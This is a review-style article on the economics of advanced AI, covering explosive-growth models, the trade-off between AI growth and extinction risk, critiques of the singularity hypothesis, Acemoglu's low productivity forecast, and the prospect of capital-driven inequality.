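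Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) corresponds to the case where ζ is 1, but Jones asks when to stop. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained, with no further risk. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so another year of AI costs 6% of a year's consumption in expected deaths and brings a gain of 10%. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and society should stop when the ratio reaches ten:

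| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption at the end (start = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |

When γ is 1, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich, but when γ is 2, it stops using AI after less than five years. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would cure diseases, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

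In the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to the assumption that stopping growth is safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, some growth usually lowers cumulative risk. But they make a weaker claim about acceleration than they did a year earlier. They now look for the growth rate that minimises risk, which they say is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between wealth and safety. AI could push growth past that rate, especially if running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running the same experiments in sequence.

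### Doubts about a temporary danger

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, questions whether the danger is temporary. He argues that high existential risk makes reducing it less valuable, unless the risk later falls. If there is a 20% risk of extinction in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely raises that to five. If the risk is 10% in every century, removing this century's risk raises the figure from nine to ten. The gain is one century in both cases, but preventing extinction now would be worth far more if later centuries were safe.

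According to an online *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's curve the best argument that the danger is temporary, but finds it weak. In the 2020 model, the hazard rate depends on how much people consume, so consuming less automatically makes them safer. Thorstad thinks the worst dangers probably come from technological advances, which could continue even if people consumed less.

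Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the 2024 model withstands this criticism. In that model, technology raises the hazard rate directly, and the planner can still lower it. This answers the objection to the old formula, but it relies on q being larger than p, which means that sacrifice has to reduce danger faster than technology adds to it. They present that condition as necessary for survival, but do not show that it holds for engineered viruses or advanced AI.

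Other readers of the 2020 version had similar doubts. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the hazard formula a vast simplification and concluded that the paper should change people's minds "a bit, but not much". Trammell responded by rewriting the model so that it no longer depended on a particular theory of growth. In July 2024 The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published evaluations by Seth Benzell and Ioannis Bournakis. Manheim, Bournakis and colleagues (2024) summarized them in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, and Aschenbrenner and Trammell published a response.

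Opponents of slowing down have used the paper with fewer reservations. The economics blog post *Stagnation is the real risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2020) recommended Aschenbrenner's popular essay on the subject. The business newsletter article *Strategy* (2PM, 2026) used the 2025 revision to argue against pausing technology. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner had warned in 2024 that their result was not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

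### Growth, new products and population

The value of γ also affects how much growth is worth in the long run. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so faster growth brings people close to it sooner but adds little afterwards. Extinction would eliminate everything that would have followed, so people who care about the distant future may put survival far ahead of growth.

Trammell has argued elsewhere that new products may lift this ceiling. Economists estimate γ from choices between products that already exist. A rich person in 1900 might have had little use for another carriage, but could not buy antibiotics or a flight at any price. People can therefore tire quickly of more of the same products and still gain indefinitely from growth that brings new ones.

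A small example shows how. Suppose that c units of a product give utility of c/(1 + c), which can never exceed 1, and that people divide their consumption equally among all products:

| Total consumption | Number of products | Consumption of each product | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.99 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

In each row, γ for the existing products is between 1.8 and 2. A hundredfold increase in consumption raises utility by only a tenth if there are no new products, but elevenfold if there are ten times as many products.

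In the risk model, γ above 1 would then no longer be enough for survival. New products make growth more valuable, but they also slow the shift towards safety. The planner gives up existing products to buy safety, and people part with these more readily the more they have of each. If the value of the future rises in line with current utility, the hazard rate falls about ninetyfold in the second row of the table but only ninefold in the third. If variety grew as fast as consumption, people would never have more of each product, the hazard rate would stop falling, and catastrophe would be certain. Long-run survival therefore requires consumption to keep growing faster than variety.

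Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question whether preventing extinction is uniquely valuable, even if all generations count equally. In a population that grows at a constant rate, 1% more people today means 1% more in every later generation. Raising the chance of survival from 90% to 90.9% also increases the expected number of future people by 1%. They therefore find that, in standard population models, other ways of helping people can be at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk.

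A larger population leaves fewer natural resources per person, which lowers income, but it also produces more ideas, which raise it. Eden and Kevin Kuruc conclude that the ideas probably matter more in the long run. Estimates from the growth models support this conclusion. With λ/β at one third, doubling the population eventually raises technology by 26%. If land's share of income is 5%, halving the land per person lowers output per person by about 3%. Together, these effects would raise income per person by about 22%.

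## The dispute over explosive growth and the review's influence

### Tasks that machines cannot do

The main objection to explosive growth is that AI may take over most work and still leave some tasks to people, and those tasks would then limit output. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Trammell and Korinek explain it with a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose that output requires many different tasks, all equally important, and that machines can do a share b of them while only people can do the rest. Workers leave the tasks that machines have taken over and spread out across the others. With capital K and labour L, output is

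Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is −1, this becomes

Y = 1/[b²/K + (1 − b)²/L]

As capital grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the second does not. Output per worker therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − b)², however many machines there are. If machines are too scarce to take over all the tasks they could do, people continue to do some of those tasks, and output is simply K + L. The table shows what happens when there are 10 units of capital per worker:

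| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share | Ceiling on output per worker with unlimited capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% | 4 |
| 75% | 8.4 | 4.4 | 53% | 16 |
| 90% | 11 | 1.2 | 11% | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 1 | 9% | 10,000 |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 9% | none |

The ceiling on output disappears only when machines can do everything, but it doesn't limit how fast the economy can grow before reaching it. A hundredfold increase in output takes about 230 years at 2% growth a year. At an average of 30% a year, which would count as explosive, it takes 17 or 18 years.

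The model is also consistent with past growth. With ρ at −1 and plentiful capital, output grows by about 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Steady automation thus produces steady growth, and AI could be the latest stage of that automation. Growth would accelerate only if machines took over the remaining tasks at a faster rate.

Wages in the table first rise and then fall. At first, automation lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which makes them more productive. Once machines can do about 91% of tasks, there is too little capital to do all of those tasks, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found the same pattern in 2024 using a similar model, fitted to economic data, in which automation reaches 100% at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek think the initial rise is robust, but they warn that today's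 data cannot show how low wages would end up.

New kinds of work could delay full automation. Trammell and Korinek warn that forecasters who count how many of today's listed tasks AI can do may underestimate how far off full automation is, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. But people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and a machine that had all of them could do the new tasks too.

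### A forecast of 1% in ten years

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, expects AI to have a far smaller effect. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated the gain by multiplying the share of tasks AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. According to MIT Sloan, he expects AI to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years. He estimated that total factor productivity, the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital, would rise by no more than 0.66% over the decade. That means about 1% more GDP once investment catches up. Lichtenberg, in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (June 2026), gave Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55%.

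These figures imply a saving of about 13% on each affected task. If AI made the same 5% of tasks almost free, the task model with ρ at −1 would give a gain of 11%. The forecast is low both because AI affects few tasks and because it makes them only somewhat cheaper.

Acemoglu's calculation covers a single decade and leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up research. Trammell and Korinek point out that many economists concentrate on production because they understand it better than research, and because machines have historically replaced low-skilled work first. They argue that AI may break this pattern, citing a study of 11 groups of occupations in which scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. Acemoglu could be right about AI that does 5% of tasks without contradicting the review, which is about what would follow if AI did nearly all of them.

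### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assessed nine reasons why such AI might still not cause explosive growth:

| Objection | Erdil and Besiroglu's reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The economic and military rewards are large, and falling costs make a ban hard to enforce | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Output could still grow about a hundredfold | Unlikely |
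| Automation takes many decades | A delay of more than 30 or 40 years is implausible | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work without supervision | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Research becomes too hard | More AI workers raise output even without new technology | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Errors in GDP have been small and show little bias | Unlikely |
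| People prefer human-made goods and services | The other tasks leave room for large gains | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them let people build more labour | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The economy is still very far from them | Very unlikely |

Several of the replies depend on the task model. If people keep 10% of tasks and ρ is −1, output can rise a hundredfold. Even if people keep 25% and ρ is −2, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, output can rise eightfold. An eightfold rise within eight years would be explosive, but over 30 years it would mean growth of only about 7% a year.

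Slow automation is one of the more serious objections to explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold increase in output spread evenly over 80 years, which is growth of about 12% a year. Over 35 years, the same increase would require 30% a year. They add that growth would be uneven, because the last tasks to be automated limit total output until then, so most of the gains would come near the end.

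Their reply on research depends on the cost of an AI worker. They estimated that computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. At that price, growth would exceed 30% a year if people saved at least 20% of their income, even without new technology. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, which is at the high end of the estimates they used, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold drop would take about eight years.

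On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI to the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The comparison supports their claim that one country cannot keep a valuable technology to itself. It is weaker evidence about domestic regulation, since England did not try to stop its own factories from using the machines.

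Nine objections can together cast serious doubt on explosive growth even if each is unlikely to block it. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means a 15% chance and "very unlikely" means 5%. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be only 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are correlated, which raises that chance. For example, if intelligence is very useful, AI will help people get around many obstacles at once. Erdil and Besiroglu still put the chance of explosive growth at about 50% if AI can do most or all work, and consider anything below 20% unreasonably low.

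Other forecasters have given lower figures. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Tom Davidson, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, tentatively gave 30% on a similar condition. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) also describes a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth in income per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. But the survey did not ask about advanced AI, and it showed the experts growth rates only for the twentieth century.

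### Doubts about self-improving AI

A stronger claim than explosive economic growth is that AI systems will improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. In the GPI working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argued that nobody has given good enough evidence for such growth.

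Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold.
- A single slow step can hold back a whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
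- Energy, the cost of factories and the size of atoms all limit hardware.
- Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in chess, weather prediction and other tests. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million times in 50 years, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

The second argument, which Thorstad credits to Aghion and his colleagues, is a version of the bottleneck objection. In the task model, automating nine tenths of the work allows a hundredfold gain instead of a tenfold one, because workers can move to the remaining tasks and each task gets ten times as many people. Improving some parts of an algorithm does not always help with the rest in this way.

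The best reply to the argument that ideas are getting harder to find uses the same history of computer chips. While research effort rose eighteenfold, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, a gain of roughly two millionfold. This matches the estimate of about 5 for λ/β in the chip industry, since 18^5 is about 1.9 million. If better chips had supplied the research effort, they would have supplied far more than the eighteenfold increase required. Growth can therefore accelerate even as new ideas become harder to find.

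Thorstad's point about chess and weather prediction also weakens this argument less than it seems to. Extra computing power can run more AI researchers in parallel, which adds research effort even if no single system becomes much more capable. But copies of one system would share the same blind spots, and they would still have to wait for factories and experiments. The reply shows that the growing difficulty of finding ideas does not by itself rule out accelerating growth, but it does not show that growth could continue until machines were thousands of times more intelligent than people.

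*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, arguing that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that AI could still improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety. In his own paper, Thorstad sets aside weaker claims about the economy, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. His paper therefore does not rebut Trammell and Korinek, whose models require AI that can replace workers but do not require it to be vastly more intelligent than humans.

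### Looking for signs in the data

In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus tested whether economic data showed signs of an approaching growth explosion driven by machines. The signs would include accelerating growth, a rapid rise in computers' share of all capital, and a rise in the share of national income going to the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek report that Nordhaus found no acceleration and no surge in computers' share of capital. Any rise in capital's share of income was modest and had other likely causes, and capital and labour were still gross complements.

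One of the two reviewers has since extended Nordhaus's tests to 2025 without changing the conclusions. The same work in progress also examined the industries that supply parts for robots and computers, where any shift toward machines building machines with little human help should appear early. It found little evidence of such a shift.

Measures of AI itself, by contrast, showed rapid change. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek cited an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. They also cited research showing that capital's share of spending on AI research was rising at an accelerating rate. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if AI speeds up research before it replaces many workers elsewhere.

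Simple arithmetic shows why there might be little warning. Suppose one industry makes up 0.5% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2% a year:

| Year | Industry's share at the start of the year | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 22% | 24% |

Growth of 2.5% in the first year would look normal for a good year, but six years later the economy would be close to explosive growth. If the industry mainly produced better AI for its own use, national statistics might show even less of this change until other industries adopted it.

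Trammell and Korinek therefore say that steady economic data cannot rule out a sudden change led by research. Such data do not support the theory either, which makes it hard to test. The tests are more informative about growth led by production, since robot factories and their suppliers would have to expand first.

Share prices are also hard to interpret. Susana Campos-Martins's GPI paper used them to measure risk from AI, but Trammell and Patel (2025) point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation could raise companies' dividends while their share prices fell.

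### Who used the review

Much of the review came from earlier economists. Trammell and Korinek drew partly on Robin Hanson's 2001 paper for their treatment of land and for the idea that rising wages eventually make robots worth building. Nordhaus supplied the tests and a result on rising wages. Aghion and his colleagues supplied the task model and the finding that automating production and research together can make growth hyperbolic. Later writers who reach the same conclusions may have learned them from these papers, so their agreement with the review is not by itself evidence that it influenced them.

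Citations and acknowledgements are better evidence of the review's influence. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the 2020 version both as a survey of the field and for the point that standard growth models can produce explosive growth. They also thank Korinek for comments. But they cite Aghion's group and Hanson directly as well, and they cite Davidson rather than the review for their threshold of 30% growth.

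Davidson's 2021 report shares two of its main arguments with the review: the results of research can feed further research, and growth explodes in many models once capital can replace labour. Davidson thanks Korinek and Trammell, among others, for reviewing drafts in depth, so they had a chance to shape the report, but the acknowledgement doesn't identify which arguments came from them. Davidson also influenced the review, since Trammell and Korinek cite his later work on AI software in their 2025 revision.

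Besides the 2024 paper with Suh, Korinek wrote a 2025 paper with Davidson, Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden on whether automating AI research is enough for a growth explosion. It extends the review's condition for hyperbolic growth, λ/(1 − α) > β, to a model in which both better hardware and better software increase the number of virtual researchers. Korinek also wrote a 2025 research agenda on the economics of transformative AI with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal. Because Korinek co-wrote the review, these papers are not evidence that it persuaded anyone else.

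Trammell moved from Oxford to Stanford University, where he had already done part of the work on the review as a visiting graduate fellow at the Digital Economy Lab. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed him about AI and inequality, describes him as a postdoctoral economist at the lab.

### Capital and inequality

In December 2025, Trammell brought one of the review's results to a wider audience in an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to become ever more concentrated. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour were gross complements. When the rich saved more, machines became less valuable and workers more valuable, which limited inequality. Once AI makes capital and labour gross substitutes, that correction disappears.

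The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest Gini coefficient for income on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth, and probably more so. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, usually their own homes, which would gain little from automation.

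The gap could then keep growing, because rich people save more and get better investments. The share of American corporate capital in privately held firms, which most people cannot invest in, has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel conclude that essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality would be a global, highly progressive tax on capital or the income from it.

The economist Brian Albrecht disagrees in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that capital's share of income may rise substantially, but argues that it would approach 100% only under extreme assumptions. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for workers, capital would have to keep growing forever for its share to get that high. For that growth to continue, the return on a new machine must stay above the cost of its depreciation plus the 3 to 5% that savers want. Rapid progress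 makes this harder by quickly making existing machines obsolete.

The formula with equal weights on capital and labour shows how much depends on depreciation. If ρ is 0.5 and both technology terms are 1, the return on capital falls as machines multiply, but never below 25% a year:

| Yearly depreciation | Return needed, if savers want 4% | What happens to capital | Labour share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
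| 10% | 14% | grows without limit | falls to zero |
| 30% | 34% | stops at about 8 units per worker | about 26% |

Albrecht is right that easy substitution does not guarantee a labour share of zero. But he calls a zero share a "knife-edge" outcome, and in this example any depreciation rate below 21% leads to it. He also argues that scarce land would eventually stop capital from growing. In Trammell and Korinek's models, as long as technology improves, this happens only if land becomes the bottleneck, and then the income would go to landowners rather than workers.

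The disagreement about tax is mainly about timing. Albrecht assumes that savers will not accept a lower return after tax, so a tax on capital leads them to invest less. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less. This matters as long as wages are a large part of income, which Albrecht expects them to be for at least a long transition. Trammell and Patel are concerned with the time after that, when the tax would have few wages left to reduce.
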